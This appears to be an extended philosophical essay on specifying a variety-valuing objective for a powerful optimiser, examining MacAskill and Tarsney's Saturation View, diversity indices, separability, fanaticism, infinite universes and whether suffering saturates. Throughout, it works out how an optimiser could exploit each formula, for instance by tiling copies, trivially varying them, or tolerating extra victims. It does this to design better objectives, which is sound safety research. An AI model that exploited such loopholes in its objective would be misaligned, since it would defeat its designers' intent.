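A product also makes the value of what happens in one place depend on what exists everywhere else. Forethought's draft argues that any view on which variety matters must give up *separability*, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. But in the draft's own formula, the values of two populations with nothing in common still add up. With a product, two such populations of equal size, each with W = 100 and D = 10, are worth 1,000 each alone, but together they have W = 200 and D = 20 and are worth 4,000 rather than 2,000.

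This encourages gambling. An optimiser would give up a guaranteed first population for a 26% chance of both and a 74% chance of nothing, because 26% of 4,000 is 1,040, which is more than the first population is worth alone. With the exponent of 0.1, two populations are worth about 2.14 times as much as one, so the optimiser would gamble only if the chance of success was at least about 47%. Under plain total welfare, the threshold is 50%.

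Multiplying total welfare by a diversity score penalises variety when total welfare is negative. A world with W = −100 scores −100 if all its inhabitants suffer identically and −1,000 if they suffer in ten different ways. An optimiser that couldn't relieve the suffering would make it uniform instead, which some people will think pointless.

### What the shares are shares of

All these scores except the number of types and Weitzman's measure use each type's share of the population, and so far each life has counted equally towards those shares, which allows another exploit. Suppose a million copies of A each have a welfare of 100, and the optimiser adds a million each of nine other kinds of being, all very simple and with a welfare of 0.001. By headcount there are now ten equally common types, so D is 10. Total welfare has risen from 100,000,000 to 100,009,000, and nearly all of it still belongs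 to the copies of A. If the simple beings need few resources, both the sum and the product reward adding them.

Leinster and Meckes point out that ecologists can measure abundance in whatever way seems relevant, such as by weight or ground cover. An author could therefore use each type's share of total welfare as its measure of abundance. A's share is then 99.991% and the order-2 score is about 1.0002, so the simple beings add almost nothing to the score.

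But then making someone happier can make the world worse. Suppose ten people with nothing in common each have a welfare of 1. W is 10 and D is 10, so the product is 100. If one of them, a sailor, rises to 20 while the others stay at 1, W rises to 29 but D falls to 2.06, and the product falls to about 60. This violates even the restricted form of Pareto that Forethought's draft keeps, since nobody's type has changed and nobody is worse off. Shares of resources look safer than either. The simple beings would use few resources and so barely affect D, and the sailor could become happier without using more.

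Resource shares don't help with copies, though. Suppose that instead of one very happy sailor there are 20 identical ones, each with a welfare of 1, alongside the nine other people, and that everyone uses the same amount of resources. The product is again about 60, and removing 19 of the sailors brings it back to 100. With W + 1,000·D, removing them raises the score from about 2,085 to 10,010. A ban on killing would protect sailors who already exist, but the specification would still rank the world of ten people above a world with the same ten plus 19 more who are just as happy. Most people who dislike a monoculture think another happy copy adds less value than a new kind of life, but very few think it makes the world worse.

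## Making each repetition worth less than the last

A specification can discourage repetition without penalising a happy copy by adding up the welfare within each type, applying a *concave* function (one that rises less and less steeply) to each subtotal, and then adding the results. With the function x/(x + 1), the first unit of welfare in a type adds 0.50 to the score, the second 0.17 and the third 0.08. Ten people of different types, each with a welfare of 1, score 5.00. Adding 19 copies of one of them, the sailor, now raises the score to 5.45 instead of lowering it, while adding 19 people of new types would raise it to 14.50.

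Some philosophers apply diminishing value to the population as a whole instead. Tarsney and Thomas discuss "variable value" views, which lie between total and average utilitarianism. On these views, an additional life adds less value the more lives there already are. In a world full of sailors, the first composer would add no more value than another equally happy sailor, so these views don't reward variety.

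Applying the function to each type separately works much better. If A yields 2.00 per unit of resource in the example of 100 patterns and each of the others yields 1.00, the best plan for 100 units now puts about 0.91 into A and 1.00 into each of the others. A gets slightly less than an equal share because its higher yield takes it past the steep part of the curve sooner.

But the optimiser can still avoid the discount for repetition by painting each copy of A a different shade. If each shade counts as a separate type, 100 of these copies score 66.7, compared with 50.2 for the varied plan. The function therefore also has to account for how similar the types are to each other.

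### How the Saturation View works

In MacAskill and Tarsney's Saturation View, each life or experience uses up some of the value available to others like it, so each repetition is worth less than the last. An earlier version of their paper proposed "similarity-based discounting", but MacAskill dropped it because of problems he considered serious, according to Forethought's replies to comments.

The current draft compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by many tiny lamps. Each experience sends current to the lamp at its own hue and to those nearby. The first few experiences around a given hue brighten that part of the wheel a lot, and later ones add less and less. In the draft, the best world is the one that lights the wheel most fully.

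In the formal version in Forethought's appendix, the calculation for a world without suffering goes as follows:

1. Every type is a point on a map, with a distance d between any two types and a measure μ of how much room each region takes up.
2. A value-bearer of type t with welfare u adds u·κ(d(t, s)/R) to the *intensity* at each point s. R is its reach, as before, and κ falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at R and beyond. The total intensity at s, written I(s), is the sum over all value-bearers.
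3. A saturation function φ turns intensity into brightness. It is concave, starts at 0 and approaches 1 without ever exceeding it.
4. Each point has a cap C(s), which is the value available there at full brightness. The value of the world is

V = ∫ C(s)·φ(I(s)) dμ(s).

The integral is a sum over very small patches of the map, each contributing its brightness times its cap times its size. The caps add up to a finite total, so there is a limit to how good any world can be. An author can give priority to the badly off by replacing u in step 2 with a concave function of u.

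Suppose the map is a line 10 units long with a cap of 1 everywhere, the reach is 1, κ falls linearly from 1 to 0, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). A life with a welfare of 1, somewhere in the middle of the line, is worth 0.61. An exact copy adds 0.29. A life that differs only in the color of a wall, 0.001 away, also adds 0.29, but a life 2 units away adds the full 0.61. Copies of the first life can never be worth more than 2 in total, however many there are, while lives spread along the whole line can be worth nearly 10.

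### The nine-cell example

Forethought's draft illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type with a cap of 1. The centre cell is for barely good value-bearers (welfare below 0.01) and lights only itself. The eight outer cells are for value-bearers with welfare of at least 0.01, and each lights itself and every cell it touches, including diagonally. A corner cell therefore lights four cells, and a cell in the middle of a side lights six. Each value-bearer divides its welfare equally among the cells it lights, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

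Suppose a world has 60 units of welfare, all from copies of one edge type. That edge type lights six cells, each of which gets 10 units and has a brightness of 10/11, so the world's score is 6 × 10/11 ≈ 5.45.

Now divide the 60 units equally among the eight outer types, so that each has 7.5. A corner type sends 7.5/4 = 1.875 to each cell it lights, and an edge type sends 7.5/6 = 1.25. The intensities are then

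- 1.875 + 2 × 1.25 = 4.375 in each corner cell,
- 2 × 1.875 + 3 × 1.25 = 7.5 in each edge cell,
- 4 × 1.875 + 4 × 1.25 = 12.5 in the centre,

and the score is 4 × 0.814 + 4 × 0.882 + 0.926 = 7.71. Variety is worth 41% more than the monoculture, although total welfare is the same.

With only 0.6 units of welfare, the monoculture scores 0.55 and the even spread 0.56. The curve is nearly straight at such low intensities, so the distribution of welfare hardly affects the score. The last column of the table shows how much extra welfare the monoculture would need to match the even spread's score.

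| Total welfare | One edge type | Eight types equally | Extra welfare needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 39% |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 | no amount is enough |

No amount is enough in the last row, or anywhere from about 20 units upwards, because six cells can never be worth more than 6. A diversity score added with a fixed weight has the opposite weakness, because total welfare outgrows it as the world gets larger.

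MacAskill intends this dependence on scale. He suggests that the total view may be roughly right in normal situations and fail only in extreme ones, much as Newton's physics does. For a town choosing between a second library and a first swimming pool, the two views have almost the same implications. But the dependence on scale also means that the specification offers little protection against tiling until the optimiser has produced a lot of welfare.

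### Setting the reach

Putting 15 units into each of the four edge types and none into the corners scores 7.77, more than spreading the 60 units evenly across all eight types. Using only two edge types on opposite sides of the grid, with 30 units each, also beats the even spread, with a score of 7.73. The corner types add little because their neighbours already light their cells.

So the reach in this example is far too wide. Someone who wanted eight kinds of life would get four, or two if making more kinds took slightly more resources. Only the rule that reserves the centre for barely good lives prevents a monoculture from winning. If the centre were an ordinary type, its copies would light all nine cells and score 7.83.

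The full theory rules this out by requiring every type to leave at least some fixed amount of the map's value out of reach. But the amount can be small, and two types could still cover everything between them. Forethought's default setting, tiny reach, is much stronger. No value-bearer can light more than a very small share τ of the map's value, so n of them light at most n·τ, and lighting everything takes at least 1/τ of them. MacAskill thinks a nearly ideal world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If τ is therefore about 10⁻²⁴, a monoculture can achieve at most that fraction of the possible value.

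If the reach is very narrow, the optimiser can again gain by repainting walls. Suppose one kind of life comes in 1,000 shades of wall paint, each in its own patch of the map with a cap of 0.001, and the reach is too short to cross from one patch to the next. A thousand copies in one shade, each with a welfare of 1, then score about 0.001, while one copy in each shade scores 0.5. The optimiser will certainly repaint, but it can never get more than 1 from all the shades together, because their caps add up to 1. The caps therefore provide a second defence against trivial variation, which the function for separate types lacked. How well this defence works depends on how well the author judges the share of the map that wall paint deserves.

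The appendix also allows reach to grow with welfare, which could favour concentrating welfare in a few individuals even when everyone is of the same type. This conflicts with MacAskill's claim that inequality is never good when variety is held fixed. Suppose a being with a welfare of 0.01 lights one cell, and a being of the same type with 0.02 lights four. The appendix, unlike the nine-cell example, doesn't divide welfare among the cells, so the happier being adds 0.02 to each of the four. It contributes about four times as much as two beings with 0.01 each contribute together.

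Forethought notes in its draft that one could rescale the contributions so that welfare is conserved. But then making someone happier can lower the score. Suppose a woman with a welfare of 1 lights only her own cell, where the brightness is 0.50. If her welfare doubles and her reach grows to four cells, each cell gets 0.5 units. The brightness of her own cell falls to 0.33, and if the other three were already almost fully lit, their gains are too small to make up for the loss. This violates the restricted form of Pareto that Forethought set out to keep. Making reach depend on a being's type instead of its welfare, as in the nine-cell example, avoids both problems.

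### Setting where the curve bends

MacAskill wants a second copy of a happy life to count for almost as much as the first, which the draft calls soft saturation. The function x/(x + 1) doesn't do this when one life is one unit, because the second copy adds only a third as much value as the first. There are two ways to get soft saturation.

One is to measure intensity in much larger units. Let K be the amount of welfare that brings a region halfway to its cap, and use x/K in place of x. With K at a million, the second copy of a life with a welfare of 1 counts for 99.9998% as much as the first. The other is to change the shape of the curve to

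φ(x) = x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k),

where a higher k keeps it straight for longer. With k = 1 this is the familiar x/(x + 1). With k = 10 it is still straight to within about one part in 10,000 when it is halfway to its limit, after which it flattens abruptly. The table shows how much a little extra welfare is worth, compared with its value in an empty region. The last column is for an unbounded alternative, the natural logarithm of 1 + x.

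| Intensity (in units of K) | k = 1 | k = 10 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 1 | 25% | 47% | 50% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.05% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.8% | almost nothing | 9% |

With k = 10, the specification works much like a quota. The optimiser makes copies of the best pattern until they have filled their region, then moves to the next-best region. Small leads also matter more than with k = 1. If A yields 1% more than any other pattern, the optimiser produces 0.62·K of welfare from A before it starts on another pattern, compared with 0.005·K when k = 1.

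The choice of K therefore matters most. Forethought's draft considers a case in which it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (10³⁶) to get halfway to the limit. With k = 1 and a 1% lead for A, the optimiser would make about 5 × 10³³ copies of A before making anything else. With resources for only 10³⁰ minds, it would make only copies of A, so the specification would produce no variety despite appearing to require it.

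If K is too low, by contrast, additional lives count for too little. Suppose K is a million and all human lives lie close together on the map. In a population of eight billion, each with a welfare of 1, another human life would count for about one 64-millionth of its full value. Few people would accept that. So K should be well above the number of similar lives in any world where the author trusts the total view, and well below the number the optimiser could make. If the optimiser's resources are much smaller than expected, there may be no such K.

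### A ceiling or a logarithm

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why the curve should have a ceiling, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but never stops rising. He thinks the limit on brightness depends on the observer, and that an impartial one would always welcome another happy person.

Another reader gives an example of what a ceiling implies. If many people have already lived a certain kind of blissful life, it could be better to give one person the first M&M anyone has ever eaten than to give that life to any number of people whose lives are bad. The arithmetic bears this out. Once a region with a cap of 1 has an intensity of a million, all further welfare there can add at most 0.000001 with k = 1. A novel sweet worth 0.00001 outweighs it. (Relieving the bad lives would add value of its own if the specification counts suffering.)

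A logarithm avoids this, because enough additional bliss always outweighs the sweet. It also protects variety fairly well. In the nine-cell example with 60 units of welfare, a monoculture would need 87% more welfare to match the even spread. With 6,000 units, it would need about 16 times as much. An author who only wants to prevent tiling could reasonably choose a logarithm.

A ceiling also limits gambling. A specification is *fanatical* if, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability, however tiny, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. Total welfare is fanatical when an optimiser maximises expected value, and so is a logarithm, though the prizes have to be much bigger. On the Saturation View, a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise yields nothing is worth at most p times the maximum. A guaranteed 7.71 out of 9 is therefore better than any such gamble with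 less than about an 86% chance of success.

A well-known argument leads towards fanaticism by small steps. Someone with a guaranteed good outcome can exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². Any stopping point seems arbitrary, but Forethought's draft gives a reason to stop once further welfare could only come from things that are already abundant. In the nine-cell example, an optimiser that starts with 60 units spread evenly accepts three trades, which raise its score if it wins to 8.85, then 8.985, then 8.998. It refuses the fourth because the score is already too close to 9 for the gain to justify another 0.1% risk of losing everything.

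### Keeping barely good lives from filling the map

A ceiling on value isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if a large enough population of barely good lives can approach it. The Saturation View therefore includes a condition called *low-welfare confinement*. This condition sets a welfare threshold ε for barely good lives, and requires that the best possible world in which everyone is at or below ε has less value than the best possible world in which everyone is above it.

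In the nine-cell example, barely good value-bearers light only the centre, so their world can't score more than 1. The draft's excellent world has 10⁵⁰ units of welfare in each outer type and scores just under 9, so no number of barely good lives can match it. On a larger map, an author could preserve this result by allowing barely good lives only in a small region, by giving them a short reach and limiting how widely they can spread, or by lowering the caps where they occur. If φ were a logarithm, about 10⁴⁵² lives with a welfare of 0.001 would be enough to overtake the excellent world while still lighting only one cell.

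This protects only worlds that are already excellent on a large scale. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post objects that, on this view, 10²⁰ distinct, barely good lives could easily be better than 10⁷ extremely good ones. The commenter is right. In the nine-cell example, enough barely good lives score nearly 1, while the even spread of 0.6 units scores only 0.56. This is consistent with MacAskill's claim that *some* excellent world is better than every barely good one.

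The threshold is a more serious weakness. In the nine-cell example, lives with a welfare of 0.011 count as good and can be of any outer type. A big enough population of them, spread over all eight types, scores closer to 9 than the draft's excellent world does, although each inhabitant has about a thousandth of the welfare. An optimiser would build that world if such lives produced the most welfare per unit of resource. An author who objects to the Repugnant Conclusion will probably object to this too. They could make the accessible part of the map grow gradually with welfare, an extension the draft mentions, but doing so through reach would bring back the problems with welfare-dependent reach.

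Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's EA Forum post, found this assumption ad hoc, and other readers also have doubts. A LessWrong reader points out that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if every type can have low welfare. Another finds the small region for barely good lives contrived, and the combination of short reach and limited spread somewhat less contrived.

Forethought's draft has two defences. The first is that value judgements may shape the map, and finding the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant is such a judgement. The second, from MacAskill, is that people can reach the same verdict without mentioning that conclusion. A future with only barely good things, however many kinds, would lack anything wonderful, and this seems a terrible loss. But the loss may come from the low quality of what exists rather than from a lack of variety. That would be a reason to limit the value of barely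 good lives, but not to describe them as all alike.

The other defence is that barely good experiences are less varied. According to the draft, experiences such as creative insight have no barely good form, and there is no reason to think that many kinds exist *only* in a barely good form. If both claims are true, nearly every kind of experience that has a barely good form also has a high-welfare form, and some kinds have only the latter. That would satisfy the condition, but perhaps only just. If the kinds that require high welfare took up 1% of the map, barely good lives could still achieve 99% of the maximum, so an excellent world would have to achieve more than 99% to be sure of being better.

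This argument is weaker if the specification counts whole lives instead of experiences. A life can include ecstasy, insight and agony and still be barely worth living overall, so barely good lives may be as varied as any others. A commenter on another copy of Forethought's post claims that such lives could all be different, so their value would add up without diminishing. Their total value can't grow indefinitely, because the caps have a finite total, but it doesn't have to for these lives to outweigh excellent ones. MacAskill accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion if the view counts experiences, and doesn't find it repugnant.

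The ad hoc condition is less of a problem for someone writing a specification, because a specification only has to rank worlds as its author would on reflection. The author can also omit the condition without losing the protection against tiling, because with a tiny reach no single type can cover more than a small part of the map, even if barely good lives aren't confined.

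## Choosing how far the requirement reaches across lives, the universe and suffering

An author who has chosen a formula must still decide what it counts, what it compares each counted item with, and whether repetition reduces the weight of suffering as it does for joy. These decisions affect one another, and a choice that is harmless for joy can be dangerous for suffering.

### Experiences, lives or societies

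The value-bearers could be whole lives or shorter events, such as experiences and achievements. Forethought's draft also mentions a two-stage scheme that applies the formula first to the events within each life and then to the lives. MacAskill leans towards shorter events, mainly because counting lives favours people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones.

Suppose a village has 1,000 farmers with nearly identical lives, each with a welfare of 2, and a hermit with a welfare of 8 whose life is unlike anyone else's. Let K, the amount of welfare that brings a region halfway to its cap, be 1,000. The farmers' region contains 2K of welfare, so extra welfare there is worth 11% of what it would be worth in an empty region. The hermit's region is almost empty, so the figure there is 98%. A doctor has one dose of medicine, which would raise a farmer's welfare by 3 or the hermit's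 by 1. The farmer's gain is worth 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 and the hermit's is worth 0.98, so the medicine goes to the hermit, even though the hermit is already four times as well off as a farmer and would benefit only a third as much.

Counting experiences mostly fixes this. If the medicine gives people a good night's sleep, that is much the same type of experience for a farmer as for a hermit, so the medicine goes to the farmer, who gains more from it. Some bias remains, because someone who would enjoy a rare hobby still takes priority over someone who would enjoy a common one.

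But counting experiences makes it harder to help the badly off. The formula can give priority to value-bearers with low welfare, which favours people whose lives are going badly if the value-bearers are lives. If they are experiences, it instead favours dull moments over delightful ones, and a pleasant afternoon counts the same for someone who has had thousands as for someone who has never had one. An author who wants to favour badly-off people therefore needs a separate term for lives. The two-stage scheme has one, but its second stage would favour the hermit again.

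The choice of unit also matters for Vitalik Buterin's worry that the best use of resources in a world of equals might be to enrich one tycoon. A fortune usually changes the kind of life its owner leads, which is all that MacAskill requires. If a billion similar people have filled their region to 5K, extra welfare there is worth 1/36 of its full value. The tycoon could then get a thirtieth as much welfare from each unit of resource as anyone else and still be the better investment. In Forethought's replies to comments, MacAskill compares this to valuing art for its own sake, which can also make an unequal world with great art better than an equal world without any. However, a painting can benefit a whole town instead of one tycoon.

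If the specification counts experiences, a different person can have the yacht each week, and most of the tycoon's experiences still occur without anyone being that rich. But the formula doesn't rank this arrangement higher, because it gives a hundred rare joys the same value whether one person has them all or a hundred people have one each.

A requirement that applies only inside each society has a larger gap. An optimiser could design one society of a million people who are all different, copy it until there are 1,000 such societies, and meet the requirement in every one. Comparing lives across all the societies closes the gap. Suppose each life has a welfare of 1 and the specification scores each type of life as x/(x + 1), where x is the type's total welfare. The copied societies contain a million types with a total welfare of 1,000 each, so they score about 999,000. If no type of life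 were repeated across the 1,000 societies, they would score 500 million.

Treating whole societies as the value-bearers has the opposite fault. A thousand societies could count as perfectly varied even if each consisted of a million copies of one person, as long as no two societies copied the same person. Treating individual lives as the value-bearers rules this out, but it can miss differences in how people live together. For example, a hundred monasteries and a hundred mining towns may contain nearly the same lives as two hundred mixed towns. An author who cares about that difference could count the kind of community someone lives in as a feature of their life.

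### One mind, one civilisation or everything

The specification needs a comparison class, the set of things that a new value-bearer can count as repeating. The narrowest choice is one mind's own past, which leaves the optimiser free to copy the whole mind. The widest is everything that ever exists, but this makes the value of a life depend on people nobody can affect.

Philosophers raised that problem long ago against average utilitarianism. On this view, the birth of a happy child makes the world better only if it raises the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, and whether it does depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, traces the objection to Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit and calls this dependence absurd. The principle at stake is separability, which holds that for any outcomes A, B and C, A is at least as good as B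 if and only if A together with C is at least as good as B together with C.

Any requirement for variety across lives will break this rule. Suppose a composer would have a welfare of 1.1 and a gardener 1.0. It is better to create the composer in an otherwise empty world, but better to create the gardener if C contains ten composers.

MacAskill argues that the Saturation View violates separability much less than its rivals. Under average utilitarianism, every Egyptian affects the value of every later birth. Under the Saturation View with a tiny reach, only Egyptians whose lives resembled the new life affect its value. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to create a new form of life instead of another replica.

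The numbers support him on Egypt. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate of about 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. Suppose all those lives are close together on the map, each has a welfare of 1, and K is 10¹². Those lives then reduce the value of a new human life by about 17%. The reduction is nearly the same for every human life, so it cancels out in a choice between two of them.

Alien lives could reduce the value of human lives far more. Tarsney and Thomas consider interstellar civilisations that produce 10³⁵ individuals each. If one such civilisation exists and its members live as humans do, a new human life is worth about 10⁻⁴⁶ of its full value, and an optimiser would give up human life for almost anything the aliens lacked. The civilisation might be too far away for any telescope to detect. An optimiser that saw a 50% chance that the civilisation existed would value human lives at half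 their full value, and would replace them with any new kind of life that had slightly more than half as much welfare.

An author who counts experiences and includes the past in the comparison class needs a far higher K than one who counts lives. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, very conservatively, that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If each dozed in the sun a thousand times, that experience, which people also enjoy, has already occurred 6.6 × 10²⁰ times.

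Separability also causes trouble with gambles. Wilkinson presents an argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism must sometimes let unaffected events decide whether a gamble is worth taking. The Saturation View avoids fanaticism by having a ceiling, and the lives of ancient Egyptians can change which gambles it accepts. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), an optimiser facing an empty region prefers a guaranteed unit of welfare, worth 0.50, to a 10% chance of 100 units, worth 0.099. If Egyptians had already put 1,000 units into that region, the curve would be nearly straight from there on, and the gamble would be worth about nine times as much as the guaranteed unit. Total utilitarians cannot keep complete separability for gambles either. A proof by Jeffrey Russell, which Wilkinson discusses, shows that it conflicts with the very weak principle that improving an option's possible outcomes, without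 changing their probabilities, makes the option better. Wilkinson thinks a more careful version of the argument still holds despite Russell's proof.

Forethought's draft speculatively suggests a comparison class wider than one mind but narrower than the whole universe. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as shared memories and character. If a distant stranger could be continuous with someone by coincidence, then perhaps lives should reduce one another's value only when they are alike enough to count, to some degree, as the same life. This would make the requirement easier to defend, because it is less controversial that variety matters within a life. It would also weaken the requirement, because an optimiser could give each copy of a blissful mind different false memories and a different temperament, and the copies would no longer be continuous with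 one another.

A more practical option is to ignore everything the optimiser can't affect. This is enough to prevent tiling, since the copies the author worries about don't exist yet. Tarsney and Thomas object to such limits in the case of average utilitarianism. An agent with this limit tries to improve only the part of the world that lies in its own future, rather than the world as a whole. Because that part shrinks as time passes, agents with the same values can work against each other.

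The same thing happens with variety. Suppose the specification again applies x/(x + 1) to each type's total. An agent can create a composer who lives now with a welfare of 3, or one who lives later with a welfare of 2. Its successor will then create either another composer with a welfare of 3 or a gardener with a welfare of 2, and will ignore anyone who has already died.

- If the first composer lives now, the successor ignores her and creates another composer, which scores 0.75 against the gardener's 0.67.
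- If she lives later, the successor takes her into account and creates the gardener, because one of each scores 1.33 and two composers score 0.83.

The first agent aims for one composer and one gardener, so it delays creating the composer and gives her a worse life only to influence its successor. The problem is solved if both agents count everything from a fixed date, when the optimiser began work. The first composer can then have her welfare of 3, and the successor will still create the gardener.

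### If everything already exists

In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that the universe may well contain infinitely many near-duplicates of everyone. There is no evidence that space has an edge, and the part we can see does not appear to curve back on itself. Time may have no end either. Long after the stars burn out, particles will still be moving, and very rarely they will form something complicated by chance. Given unlimited time, they will form a near-duplicate of the whole galaxy infinitely often.

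Every physically possible type would then exist in unlimited numbers. If the comparison class includes everything that exists, each type is already fully realised and an optimiser can't raise the score. A reader commenting on Forethought's replies calls this evaluative paralysis. MacAskill accepts in his draft that we may well live in such a universe.

Total utilitarianism has a similar problem. Bostrom points out in *Infinite Ethics* that in a finite world, what matters is the absolute difference an act makes, however small a part of the whole it is. This no longer helps if the total is infinite, because adding a finite amount leaves it unchanged. If there is also infinite suffering, the total is undefined. The Saturation View gives every such world a finite score, which can still rise when some types of life are missing. Infinitely many copies of one life cover only the types close to it,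 so adding a few very different lives makes that world better. This doesn't help if no type is missing.

Uncertainty makes the paralysis less serious. Suppose an optimiser gives a 99% chance to a universe that is already full and a 1% chance to a finite one that is mostly empty. Nothing it does matters in the full universe, so it chooses as if the universe were mostly empty and goes on producing variety. This is what the specification's author wanted, though it is strange to act only on a hypothesis that is 99% likely to be false. Uncertainty doesn't help total utilitarianism in the same way because, as Schwitzgebel notes, even a 0.01% chance of an undefined total makes the whole expected value undefined.

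MacAskill leans towards a mathematical repair in Forethought's draft. The *hyperreals* are a number system that adds infinite numbers to the ordinary ones, along with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Let the intensity at some point be an infinite number ω. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), one more unit of welfare adds

φ(ω + 1) − φ(ω) = 1/((ω + 1)(ω + 2)),

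which is infinitesimal but still positive. Another happy life then always makes the world slightly better.

Comparing infinite quantities in this system can depend on a choice of *ultrafilter*, a rule about which infinite sets count as large, and there seems to be no principled way to choose one. MacAskill answers that the arbitrary choice matters little because the hyperreals only break ties between worlds with the same ordinary score. But if every type already exists without limit, all the worlds an optimiser can bring about have the same ordinary score, so the hyperreals have to break a tie in every decision.

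The repair also brings back tiling. The millionth extra copy of a life adds 1/((ω + 1,000,000)(ω + 1,000,001)), which is only an infinitesimal fraction less than the first copy added, because the optimiser's own copies are negligible next to an infinite stock. The optimiser will therefore pick whichever type of life adds most and copy it for ever. Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result for several views that depend only on welfare levels. As the unaffected population grows, those views come to agree with views that simply add up a value for each individual.

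Schwitzgebel doesn't find endless repetition depressing. He imagines a cosmos that runs from a Big Bang to a Big Crunch, then replays exactly the same events. The replay might add as much value as the first run, less value or none, or it might make things worse. He compares this to a goldfish with a thirty-second memory swimming round a ring-shaped pool. On every lap it meets the same reeds and other goldfish, and enjoys them as if they were new. He argues that stopping the goldfish would be a harm, even after a vast number of laps, so repetition must add something. He allows that the first lap may be special, and says that if the value of later laps doesn't shrink towards zero, an infinite replay has infinite value.

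That condition fails under a specification with a ceiling. It also fails under one that uses a logarithm, but the total is still infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The goldfish is also already alive and wants to keep swimming. A second goldfish would not be disappointed if it were never created, so the argument is a better reason to let existing beings repeat their pleasures than to create more beings.

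Limiting the comparison class to what the optimiser can affect still leaves it infinite. Schwitzgebel argues that raising a hand deflects photons whose effects spread for ever, and that one of them eventually helps an astronomer in a future galaxy to win a prize. Whoever writes the specification therefore needs to set a finite region and period, such as the galaxies within reach until their stars burn out. Any such border is somewhat arbitrary. If nothing beyond it counts, the optimiser gains nothing by placing copies there, but it also has no reason to avoid causing harm there.

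### Whether suffering should saturate

In Forethought's draft, MacAskill asks readers to compare two hells. In Diverse Hell, an enormous number of people each endure a different form of torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. Uniform Hell has the same number of people, all perfect copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. Uniform Hell contains more suffering, but MacAskill weakly feels that Diverse Hell is worse. He notes that Dante and other writers described varied hells, although the variety partly serves to fit each punishment to a sin. Sisyphus suffers from the repetition itself, because he must push the same boulder up the same hill for ever.

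The draft offers three ways to treat suffering:

| Treatment | Which hell is worse, if both are vast | One more torture where there are already very many |
|---|---|---|
| Only joy saturates, and suffering adds up | Uniform | Counts in full |
| Both saturate, with equal limits | Diverse | Counts for almost nothing |
| Both saturate, but suffering has a larger limit | Diverse | Counts for almost nothing, but only once there is much more suffering |

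If suffering adds up without limit while joy has a ceiling, enough mild suffering can outweigh any utopia. The best world in the nine-cell example is worth less than 9, so 9,000 lives with a welfare of −0.001 outweigh it. A larger map takes more lives, but some number is always enough. Tiny risks of suffering can also determine which option ranks higher. In MacAskill's example, a billion billion galaxies of bliss come with a one-in-Graham's-number chance of a great many barely bad lives (Graham's number is too long to write out in the observable universe). With enough such lives, that option ranks below a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering. A more practical worry is that any large civilisation contains some misery. If one in a trillion of 10³⁰ lives has a welfare of −1, the suffering comes to 10¹⁸. Unless the caps on joy add up to more than that, the optimiser would rank an empty universe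 higher.

Letting suffering saturate avoids these results but leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose K is 1 and a region with a cap of 1 already contains a million units of a certain kind of torture. No amount of further torture of that kind can lower the score by more than 0.000001, while one new life with a welfare of 0.001 in an empty region raises it by about 0.001. The optimiser would therefore accept any number of extra victims in exchange for one life that is barely worth living. It would also neglect existing victims, since rescuing half of them raises the score by only 0.000001.

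MacAskill considers this family of problems the strongest argument against his view. He replies that any view that sets a lower limit on value and maximises expected value has similar implications. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being in an empty universe and a 50% chance of being in one that already contains enormous suffering. It can do nothing or choose an act that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, these views imply that the agent should choose the act. His reply shows that the problem is hard to avoid, but it doesn't make the problem acceptable. An author can still reject the lower limit and accept the fanaticism.

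In Forethought's replies, MacAskill mentions a variant in which all suffering belongs to a single type, so that a variety of tortures is no worse than the same amount of one torture. If suffering also saturates, this variant makes the problem worse, because enough headaches would make a new torture add little badness, whereas with separate types only similar tortures would have that effect.

MacAskill also says that further suffering counts for little only in highly unusual situations, with astronomical numbers of near-copies. That depends on the comparison class. If an infinite universe already contains unlimited instances of every kind of torture, a specification that compares each torture with everything gives the next one zero or infinitesimal weight. Even a finite past could contain enough common pains to make the next one count for little. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, again conservatively,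 that 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived in the last 500 million years, and many of them must have gone hungry. An author who wants suffering to saturate should at least exclude from the comparison whatever the optimiser can't affect.

The choice of unit also affects how suffering counts. If the value-bearers are lives, the torture of someone whose life is good overall doesn't count as suffering. Torture that lowers her lifetime welfare from 10 to 2 only reduces the joy in her region, and if many people live as she does, that reduction counts for almost nothing. Making suffering add up wouldn't protect her, because her lifetime welfare is still positive. Counting experiences would protect her, because the torture would then count as a bad experience in its own right.

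Some philosophers think that repetition can make pain matter less even to the person who feels it. Bramble's *Passé Pains* discusses people who aren't bothered by certain pains, and argues that those pains have become "just more of the same" and are no longer bad for them. Bramble also holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019), by Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira, replies with a dilemma. If repetition removes the value of pleasures but not the badness of pains, the view is implausibly asymmetric. If it removes both, a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering. Even if Bramble is right, his explanation doesn't extend to separate victims, because the thousandth person to be tortured has not felt the other 999 tortures.

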